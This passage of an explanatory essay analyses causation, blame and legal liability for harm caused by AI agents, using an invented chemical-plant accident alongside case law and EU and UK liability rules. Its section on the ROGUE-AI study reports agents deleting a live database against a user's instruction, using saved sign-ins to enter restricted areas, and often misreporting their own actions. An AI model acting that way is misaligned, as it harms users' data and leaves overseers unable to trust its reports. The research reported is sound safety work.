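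- *The batch is typical.* If the agent had left the temperature at 140 °C in the batch that exploded, the probability would be much lower. At the pilot plant, the chemistry makes it almost certain that the vessel would have survived without the temperature change.

The same reasoning applies to the competent engineer. If three in ten such engineers would have chosen 150 °C or higher, the probability that using the agent made the difference is 70 percent. However, it is difficult to find out how many would have done so.

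Sardianos and colleagues propose estimating a similar probability for a single event by replaying it. An investigator would rerun the recorded events many times with one agent's action removed and count how often the harm disappears:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

If the full replay almost always ends in harm, v(X) is roughly the probability that removing X would have prevented the harm. An investigator can't replay a burst vessel, but could replay the agent's decision and test the chemistry separately. Sardianos and colleagues accept that replay may be impossible if a company keeps its model closed and changes it without notice. In that case, they would make no claim about causation.

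Replaying the event with one agent removed is misleading when several agents could do the same job. Suppose three agents run the plant, and any one of them would have raised the temperature if the others had not. Removing one changes nothing, so each agent's individual effect, v, is 0, but removing all three prevents the burst. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents in this way. To detect it, they subtract the sum of the individual effects from the effect of removing all the agents together, then divide the result by that joint effect. The three agents score (1 − 0)/1 = 1, which indicates that the harm came from the combination. A chain of three agents, each of them necessary, would score (1 − 3)/1 = −2. The measure is untested, and a company that installs spare agents for reliability would get the same suspicious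 score.

### Testing causal claims by rebuilding incidents

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test causal claims about real incidents by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline, runs AI agents in the rebuilt version, and compares the results with those from a *matched control*, an otherwise identical copy without the suspected cause.

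In one case, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The agent's development work reportedly shared a database with the live site. In a reconstruction of the case, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a demonstration program. The program's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

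Wang and colleagues treat each report as a claim that a hazard H makes a harm h more likely. For an AI model M, the size of the effect is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out. This solves the problem of comparable batches, because the two versions are identical apart from the hazard. The claim is correct for model M if τ_M is greater than zero.

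A replication has to meet five conditions.

- An agent can reach the hazard, which the researchers check by running a deliberately reckless program.
- The harm cannot occur without the hazard, so the same reckless program must do no harm in the control.
- The two versions differ only in the hazard.
- An agent doing the task in an ordinary way would come across the hazard.
- Every detail comes from the report or its original sources, with neutral defaults where they are silent, and the builders add no rule, hint or pressure.

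If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication. The conditions on ordinary work and faithful detail determine whether the researchers have tested the hazard described in the report or a different one.

AI agents did most of the searching and building, and an AI model from another company reviewed each build. Ordinary program code determined whether harm had occurred, without relying on the agents' own accounts, because agents often misreport what they have done. From 253 reports, the system built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek then ran each replication, usually three times.

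The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. The excess fraction is about 99 percent, so nearly all of the harm came from the hazards. In a copy of the Australian government health portal that an OpenAI agent had entered, the five models used a saved sign-in to reach the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of 30 control sessions.

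Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of the replications. This is higher than one would expect from the harm rates for current models.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs with the five current models | 57 |
| Harm only when older or weaker models ran the same version | 23 |
| Harm after the researchers changed the replication | 16 |
| No harm | 12 |

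The five current models reproduced 53 percent of the cases in the main runs, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in only 32 cases. The changes in the 16 later successes were limited to giving agents more turns, restoring details of the original product, or removing things the report did not mention, and the controls received the same changes. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an incident is possible, but the 89 percent does not measure how often today's agents repeat reported accidents.

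The results are also relevant to whether a better agent would have helped. Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while those between the five models explained only 2 percent. Replacing one current model with another usually affected the harm rate much less than changing the task or its surroundings.

To find out why agents took a harmful step, Wang and colleagues went back to that step in 208 harmful sessions and changed one thing at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one change reduced the harm by at least half, and in 62 of these, several changes each did so. As at the pilot plant, one accident often had more than one cause. In a related test on whole sessions, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody could have given the agent at the pilot plant such a warning, because nobody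 knew about the decomposition.

Some of the checks are less reassuring. A different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, and the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 cases. Seven of the replications that produced harm had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so part of the effect may come from something else. The researchers also ran ten of the replications in two commercial coding products, and only one incident repeated.

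### From "can cause" to "did cause"

Halpern distinguishes general causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causation, as in "smoking caused this man's lung cancer". ROGUE-AI provides evidence of general causation. A successful replication shows that the hazard can lead current models to cause the harm, which makes a report more believable, but it cannot show that this happened in the original incident. Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' internal records, and few reports even name the AI model involved. A failed replication does not disprove a report either, because the report may leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful action.

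The study also tests the agent with the hazard removed, but it includes no test without the agent, so it cannot show whether a person doing the same task would have made the same mistake.

All the cases involve digital harms, such as deleted files, mistaken payments and leaked data. Simulating the pilot plant would raise a further problem. Researchers could build one version in which the mixture decomposes at 150 °C and a matched control in which it stays stable. An agent that could not detect the difference would probably choose 155 °C in both. The simulated vessel would burst in one version and survive in the other, so the effect would be close to 1. This would confirm that the decomposition bursts the vessel, but the researchers would have built that into the simulation themselves, and they could have known to include it only after the accident revealed it.

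The agent's choice would be more informative than the burst. If the original model chose 155 °C in 19 runs out of 20, the decision in the accident was probably not a rare slip. To find out whether using AI mattered, the researchers would also have to give the same task and information to human engineers and count how many chose 150 °C or more.

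## Who can fairly be blamed for an effect nobody foresaw

If most of the engineers given that task also chose 150 °C or more, it would be hard to blame anyone at the pilot plant merely for choosing 155 °C. But a worker injured when the vessel burst would still expect the company to explain what happened and pay for treatment. "Who is responsible?" can mean who is to blame, who should explain what happened, or who should pay, and the answers can differ.

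### Four meanings of "responsible"

- *Having caused the harm.* The agent's temperature change, the operator's approval and the small vent all did.
- *Deserving blame.* A party deserves blame if it acted wrongly, for example by taking a risk without good reason, and has no adequate excuse.
- *Owing an explanation.* The injured can demand to know what the party did and why.
- *Owing repair.* The party has to make up for the harm, for example by paying for treatment.

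The agent caused the burst and can print a description of its own steps, but it owes nobody anything. An insurer may have to pay for the damage even though it caused none of it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be wrong to blame the driver, but he would also be wrong to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener uses the case in *AI and Responsibility* to argue that people owe an explanation if they caused a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the duty required. The driver could briefly explain that he took care but it was not enough.

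Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that if you fail to do something you had reason to do, you still have reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow or make it up to them. The same idea supports a duty of repair.

In a slightly different version of the accident, the company heats a small sealed sample to 155 °C before allowing that temperature, and nothing happens, because the decomposition needs an impurity that builds up only in the large vessel. The company has taken the obvious precaution and probably deserves no blame. It still owes the injured an account of what it tested and why it trusted the result. It also owes them repair, since it stood to gain from the higher yield while they bore much of the danger.

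Not everyone accepts Kiener's view, and he admits that his argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people have to answer only for what reflects their judgment, which excludes the lorry driver. The dispute matters less at the plant, because running the reactor at 155 °C did reflect somebody's judgment, and the company would have good reason to revise how it makes such decisions.

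In Kiener's view, responsibility is abundant. The operator, the engineers who sized the vent and the developer's staff may all owe an explanation, and sharing that duty doesn't reduce it for any of them. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger when it concerns blame.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons.

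1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, what a machine does once it learns its own behaviour.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when learned behaviour causes harm, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias argues that an operating manual passes control of a device from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the device will do. A person who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to do that. A machine that keeps learning has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's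 owner did not choose it.

Sparrow's example is an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as with artillery that may miss, but did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

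### Where the argument fails

The first premise is plausible only if the control and foresight can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame the driver for drinking before setting out. Similarly, a company that connects an unpredictable agent to a reactor has full control when it decides to do so.

The second premise is true of particular actions, but people can limit what a machine does without predicting each action. A lift manufacturer may not know which floor an adaptive lift will wait at, yet can make sure it never moves with its doors open. The pilot plant's owner could not predict which temperature the agent would propose, but could have set the interlock just above 140 °C. The argument works only if machine learning removes all the control that matters for blame, and it removes only some of it.

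Another reason the accident fits the second premise badly is that the agent announced its choice, and the operator saw "155 °C" before anything happened. Nobody knew how the mixture would behave at that temperature. That would have been equally true if a human engineer had proposed 155 °C, so any gap in blame here comes from the unknown chemistry. Matthias's argument would apply better if the agent had changed the temperature at night without asking.

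The third premise is the most secure for present systems. Shutting down or retraining the agent may prevent another accident, but it is not punishment in the ordinary sense. A few philosophers think a machine without feelings could still deserve blame. Even if they are right, that would not excuse the people around it, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm. For example, if a manager leaves an untrained worker in charge of a reactor and the worker carelessly causes an accident, the manager is still to blame.

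A responsibility gap also requires that somebody *ought* to be to blame, and some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias describes one in which a technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, use this possibility to deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

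Tracing blame back to the decision to deploy supports blaming the company for taking a careless risk, but doesn't by itself support blaming it for the burst, because the risk was equally careless on every day that nothing burst. Sparrow's officer might likewise deserve blame for sending out an unreliable weapon, but that is a different and usually lesser wrong than ordering the killing of prisoners.

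### Many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems to deserve blame for it. This is called the *problem of many hands*. At the pilot plant, one engineer tests the process at 140 °C because the company plans to run it at that temperature. Another sets the interlock at 160 °C to leave room for ordinary fluctuations. A third sizes the vent for the reactions already documented. The operator approves a temperature that the interlock allows. Each decision is defensible, but together they allow the agent to run the process in a 20-degree range that nobody has studied.

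Many philosophers think that a group can be to blame in such a case even if none of its members is. The company could have required a new test before anyone, human or AI, exceeded a tested temperature, which no single engineer could have done. Blaming a company makes more sense than blaming a reactor because a company has procedures for making decisions and can change them. Still, someone at the company had the job of dividing up the work, so an individual may also be at fault, depending on what the managers knew.

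### How much did anyone have to foresee?

Ignorance excuses people only if they were not at fault for being ignorant. Nobody foresaw that this mixture would decompose at 150 °C, but whether people could have foreseen the danger depends on how generally one describes it.

| Danger | Who could foresee it | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| This mixture decomposes at 150 °C | Nobody, without a test | Stay well below 150 °C |
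| A new reaction may start above the tested temperature | Any process engineer | Test a sealed sample, or limit the agent to 140 °C |
| An agent told to raise the yield will tend to leave the tested range | The developer, and a well-informed buyer | Tell the agent and the operator where the range ends |
| Something may go wrong | Everyone | None, short of closing the plant |

A reasonable standard is that a foreseen danger supports blame if it was specific enough to suggest a precaution, the precaution would probably have worked, and its cost was reasonable for the risk. The second and third rows meet that standard, partly because a sealed test costs little compared with a burst vessel. If only the description in the first row counted, a company could avoid blame by never testing anything, and if the one in the last row were enough, everyone who ever ran a reactor would be to blame for whatever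 happened in it.

Two of the earlier cases show that blame is not automatic under this standard. Abbott could foresee in general terms that ritonavir might have another crystal form, and T2 Laboratories that its reaction might run away, but neither company knew the specific danger. Abbott had already looked for another form, so it is hard to say what else it should have done short of a wider search. T2, however, apparently ignored the consultant's suggestion of a hazard study.

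The number of decisions matters too. Suppose that one in 500 steps beyond a tested range causes a runaway reaction. An operator who approves one step can reasonably expect nothing to happen. If the agent takes 100 such steps in a year, and they are independent of each other, the chance of at least one runaway is

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The company decided to let the agent keep taking these steps, so it should have expected trouble sooner or later. Matthias dismisses overall reliability statistics because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform well does not let us predict what one lift will do. That is a fair point about blame for a single action, but a careful buyer needs to know the overall accident rate when deciding whether to put a system to work.

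### Whether a gap would matter

Some accidents will still be nobody's fault, such as the version in which the sealed test finds nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a problem. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. He considers the objection that companies will take less care if nobody can be blamed. He replies that anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still blameworthy, however autonomous the machine.

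Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that Königs's idea of a harmless responsibility gap is as incoherent as a calamity that bothers nobody, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it. This argument settles little beyond the meaning of "responsibility gap". An explosion that is nobody's fault may be regrettable without an AI agent's involvement making it any worse.

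Champagne also argues that a truly autonomous machine breaks the causal link to its makers, so calling them negligent is a mistake. By autonomy he means something close to free will, which the agent at the pilot plant lacks. It acted on the company's instruction, through controls the company had connected. He also suggests that companies publicly accept the consequences before they release such machines, and this suggestion does not depend on his argument about autonomy. A company that did so would owe repair even if nobody deserved blame.

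Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. When every option sacrifices something important, he argues, handing the choice to a machine could spare people the burden of living with it. Deciding which of two damaged units to save during a fire might be such a choice. Raising a reactor's temperature for a better yield is not, because keeping it at 140 °C would have wronged nobody.

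### Whom people actually blame

People do not necessarily assign blame according to any of these arguments. Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that philosophers call it patently absurd to blame robots, but in a series of experiments, people did so in some contexts.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that the blame people place on AI systems is useful evidence, even though the systems cannot be responsible. They sort it into three kinds: people who blame a system because they don't understand it show that it lacks transparency, those who say it overruled them show that humans lost control, and those who condemn the outcome as unacceptable show that the system crossed a moral line. The article is an opinion piece with no new data, although it draws on earlier research, including Killoran's doctoral thesis. Public reactions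 may show investigators where to look, but they can also be wrong about the cause, as the popular explanation of Castle Bravo apparently was for 70 years.

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2025) compared reactions to identical harms caused by human-driven and autonomous vehicles, and by human and robot soldiers. People blamed human drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles. As the human became less involved, blame shifted towards others, such as the manufacturer.

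Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. In three studies with 628 participants in total, blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on which was the machine.

Without such information, people may suspect the machine. In an experiment with 2,647 people, participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when they knew no details of the accident. After early reports from the pilot plant, people might therefore blame the AI heavily, then shift that blame to the operator or the company once they learned that either had broken a rule. That is a guess, because these experiments mostly concern vehicles and soldiers. People may judge a previously unrecorded chemical reaction differently from a familiar danger such as a pedestrian's death.

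### The operator who said yes

Operators may be especially likely to be blamed. In experiments where a machine handed control to a person and harm followed, people eligible for jury service tended to blame the person more than the machine, its developer or the company. When one person handed control to another, participants blamed the two equally.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes such operators as a "liability sponge". After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. Htin argues that people who passively watch a reliable machine inevitably lose attention. People also trust machines too readily. In a simulated fire he cites, every participant followed a robot guide instead of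 using a clearly marked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A company that relies on human attention should plan for these tendencies and shares the blame if it does not, though they do not excuse watching television at work.

Sometimes an operator cannot check everything an AI agent does. Everett Lupton, an attorney, told Live Science that nobody can keep track of every action an advanced agent takes. Suppose an agent proposes a change every 30 seconds, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. In an eight-hour shift, the operator receives 960 proposals and has time to check 24 of them, or 2.5 percent. It would be unfair to blame the operator for missing a dangerous proposal among the rest. If the operator signed a statement that all 960 were checked, the operator deserves some blame for signing falsely, but so does the manager who set up a job that could be done only that way.

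The operator in the invented accident had only one proposal to consider, so lack of time is not an excuse. Whether the operator can fairly be blamed depends on what the company had told them. An operator who knew that 140 °C was the highest tested temperature, and had the authority to refuse, should have asked for a test. If the screen showed only that 155 °C was within the interlock's limit, the operator had no reason to think a test was missing, and the blame belongs with whoever decided what the screen would show.

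## Legal liability for unforeseen physical damage

A court can order a company to compensate a worker injured at the pilot plant without deciding who is morally to blame. The usual claim is for *negligence*, which requires that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. The harm must also have been *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated that kind of harm. When the physical event was unexpected, most of the difficulty lies in deciding how broadly to define the kind of harm.

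### Four accidents that surprised everyone

In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers unloading a ship at Casablanca let a plank fall into the hold, which contained vapour from leaking tins of petrol. The plank struck a spark, and the resulting fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have expected the spark, although a falling plank could obviously have done some damage. The English Court of Appeal made the workers' employer, which had chartered the ship, pay for the entire loss. Under this rule, anyone whose carelessness could foreseeably have done some damage had to pay for all the damage that followed directly, however surprising.

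The rule lasted until *The Wagon Mound* (1961). In 1951, the ship *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing another vessel. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, asked whether the oil was dangerous, and restarted work when he thought it was safe. Hot metal then ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from New South Wales, ruled that the operators did not have to pay for the fire, even though anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf. *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, a note in the *Sydney Law Review*, quotes the judgment's phrase for the new test, "the foresight of the reasonable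 man".

In a second case about the same fire, the owners of two ships at the wharf sued and won. The Privy Council found from their evidence that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known of a small but real risk of fire, which he could have avoided at no cost. The wharf's owners had reason not to argue this in the first case, because if the fire was foreseeable, their own welders had been careless too, and at the time that would have defeated their whole claim. So a court's finding that nobody could have foreseen an event depends partly on what the parties chose to prove.

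In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, the House of Lords held the Post Office liable for burns from an explosion that nobody could have foreseen. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring with one of the lamps and it fell into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. According to the judgment (published on BAILII), his injuries were mainly burns, which were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

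The case closest to the pilot plant is *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A factory hardened metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800 °C, under loose asbestos-cement covers that kept the heat in. Doughty had gone there to give the foreman a message, according to the judgment on BAILII. A colleague accidentally knocked a cover into one of the baths, and about a minute later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty. Later tests showed that the cover material changes chemically above about 500 °C and releases water, which had turned to steam. The factory had bought the covers from a reputable manufacturer, and nobody in the industry had known of the danger. *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, an online summary of the case, records that Doughty lost because the employer's duty covered only the foreseeable risk, which was splashing.

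### How broadly to describe the harm

*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile. In both cases, people knew that something hot could burn someone, and it did so in a way they had not foreseen. The judges reached different results largely because they described the harm at different levels of detail.

| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Description the judges used |
|---|---|---|---|
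| *The Wagon Mound* | Damage from spilled oil | Fire from oil burning on water | Narrow |
| *Hughes* | Burns from a lamp | Burns from exploding paraffin vapour | Broad |
| *Doughty* | Burns from molten liquid | Burns from an eruption after a chemical change | Narrow |
| Pilot plant | Injury from a runaway reaction | Injury from a decomposition nobody had recorded | – |

Later judges have tended towards broad descriptions of the harm that must be foreseeable. In 2000, the House of Lords made a London council pay a boy who was paralysed when an abandoned boat fell on him. The council had not foreseen that he would prop the boat up with a car jack to repair it, but it could have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. In 2004, the Privy Council cast doubt on *Doughty*.

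The injured worker at the pilot plant would argue that any process engineer could foresee a runaway reaction above the tested temperature. The company would cite *Doughty* and reply that nobody could foresee this particular decomposition. The worker has the better argument, because heating the reactor to 155 °C without a test was careless precisely because it might start an unknown reaction, and such a reaction caused the injury. In *Doughty*, knocking the cover into the bath was careless because it might cause a splash, but the injury came from an unrelated chemical change.

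If the company had run a sealed test first and found nothing, it would probably not have been careless. The negligence claim would then fail however the judge described the harm, and the worker would have to seek compensation another way.

### Paying without having been careless

*Strict liability* is a legal duty to pay for damage that applies without proof of carelessness. In England it goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Water from a mill owner's new reservoir had broken into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped.

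This rule would be little help to anyone hurt inside the plant. When a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector, the House of Lords rejected her claim in *Read v Lyons* (1947) because nothing had escaped from the site. The rule also does not cover kinds of damage that nobody could have foreseen. A tannery near Cambridge spilled solvent for years, which seeped through the ground to a water company's borehole more than a mile away. In 1994, the House of Lords ruled that the tannery did not have to pay because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage.

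American courts apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, of which blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, such an activity has two features:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
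- It is not in common use.

Running an AI agent would be a weak candidate for strict liability on its own, since most agents handle documents and code. A lawyer would have a stronger case by describing the activity as letting an agent take a reactor into untested conditions. But reasonable care could remove much of that risk, for example by testing a sealed sample or setting the interlock just above 140 °C, and the better such safeguards work, the harder it is to call the agent's use abnormally dangerous. For a similar reason, a federal appeals court refused in 1990 to impose strict liability on the manufacturer of a toxic, flammable chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court held that carelessness had caused the leak and that a negligence claim could deal with it.

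The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. The argument for doing so is stronger for the most capable models if nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. A judge would first have to accept that a serious risk remains after every reasonable precaution, which would be easier to prove if developers had said so in public.

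### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which now expressly include software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that first go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the EU moved the start date a day earlier because the original date left products sold on 9 December outside both the old law and the new one.

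As of October 2026, the new rules do not yet cover any accident. If the pilot plant's owner bought the agent before the changeover, the 1985 directive would still apply, even if the vessel burst in 2028. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether standalone software counts as a product under that directive.

Suppose the company bought the agent in 2027. The developer would be the manufacturer under the directive, unless the company had built the agent for its own use, in which case the company would be. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. An injured worker could therefore claim. The company could not claim for its reactor, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

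The worker would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better agent would not prove this by itself. The worker could argue that anyone buying software to control a reactor is entitled to expect a warning when it leaves the tested range.

#### Evidence and presumptions

An outsider will find it difficult to prove a defect in an AI system because the developer holds most of the evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could help the claimant a great deal if the evidence is a million lines of logs.

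The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of such a defect.

The agent at the pilot plant did not obviously malfunction, since it raised the temperature as it had proposed and stayed within the interlock's limit. The worker might therefore have to rely on a further presumption for cases of great technical or scientific complexity. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is *likely*. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

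The operator's approval of the change would not reduce what the developer owed the worker, because a third party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If the operator was the person hurt, the court could reduce the award for the operator's own fault. No contract or national law can cap or exclude what the developer owes an injured person under the directive.

#### The development-risk defence

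The developer's most relevant defence is the *development-risk defence*, which protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is objective, so it does not matter that the developer's own staff did not know. The relevant period lasts as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating its agent has to keep up with the science.

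The developer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, so it is not enough that nobody had recorded the decomposition at the pilot plant. If the defect is the agent's tendency to leave the tested range without a warning, the developer could have found it by trying the agent on a simulated plant. If the defect is that the agent lacked information about this reaction, a routine sealed test of the mixture would have revealed it. The defence would be much better suited to damage caused by new physics or by an effect that no existing instrument could detect.

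The law is less settled on what counts as available knowledge. In a 1997 case about the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went on sale. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to read. An AI model, however, may well have learned from such a journal. If a developer's model had learned an obscure warning about a mixture, the developer would struggle to argue that the warning was inaccessible.

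Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the old directive, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. Member states can keep such exceptions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also create new ones, but only if these are limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and are proportionate. A country could try to exclude the defence for AI systems that control chemical plants, for instance, but it would first have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

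### The British statement on AI

English law has no comparable rule for software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an AI system probably counts as a product only when it is part of something tangible, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the Act. Until the Act changes, someone injured because of a purely software agent will usually have to prove negligence.

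*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics. It deals mainly with how negligence applies to AI, and it describes existing law and does not propose reforms. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but it is likely to be influential because few cases about AI have reached judges.

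Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the drafters as considering it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer of an autonomous system would be liable for harm, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The word "kind" raises the same problem as in *Hughes* and *Doughty*, but here it applies to what the AI does. That helps the worker at the pilot plant, because it is foreseeable that an agent told to raise the yield would try a higher temperature, even if the reaction that follows is not.

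The drafters also compare an autonomous AI system to a child. An adult who carelessly gives a child the chance to do harm usually remains liable, even if the child acted deliberately. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains this part of the statement for injury lawyers. In *Hughes*, too, the Post Office had to pay although a child had moved the lamp. The pilot plant's owner could therefore not avoid liability by arguing that the agent itself had chosen 155 °C.

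The statement also helps defendants to some extent. A negligence claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. A company that trains a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of it, or for uses that someone else didn't test enough. The developer of a narrow application, such as an agent for running reactors, is much more likely to be liable.

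Employers are less able to pass liability on, because some duties, including the duty to provide a safe system of work, stay with them even if they hand the task to someone else. In the drafters' example, a hospital trust that uses a defective diagnostic tool cannot defend itself against an injured patient's claim by blaming the tool's developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech old law part 2* that the trust can still ask the developer to contribute to the cost. By the same reasoning, the pilot plant's worker could sue the employer, but would probably still have to show that somebody had been careless.

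If a developer should have recorded an agent's inputs and did not, a judge may read the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Experiments can also fill gaps in the evidence, as they did in *Doughty*. Where several wrongdoers together caused harm that none of them would have caused alone, a court may hold each liable for having *materially contributed* to it. The drafters give the example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The principle would not help the claimant if one of the causes was nobody's fault, such as a pump that failed despite good maintenance.

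Law Gazette reports that consultation respondents asked about "liability gaps". Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged a gap where harm occurs even though using the AI was reasonable. He thought the separate difficulty of proving causation was more theoretical than real. The pilot plant with a clean sealed test falls into the gap he acknowledged, and the worker has no remedy there under English negligence law.

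### American law

US state courts also rely mainly on negligence, but they consider foreseeability in deciding up to three questions: whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it took enough care, and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to stress how strange the particular chain of events was.

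Abungu is most concerned about duty, because a judge decides that question and can end the case before a jury hears it. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states do, and most of those look at whether the particular injury or risk was foreseeable. Abungu wants judges to accept, as a general category of foreseeable harm, that autonomous agents can injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would then consider the details when deciding whether the developer took enough care and whether its conduct was closely enough connected to the injury.

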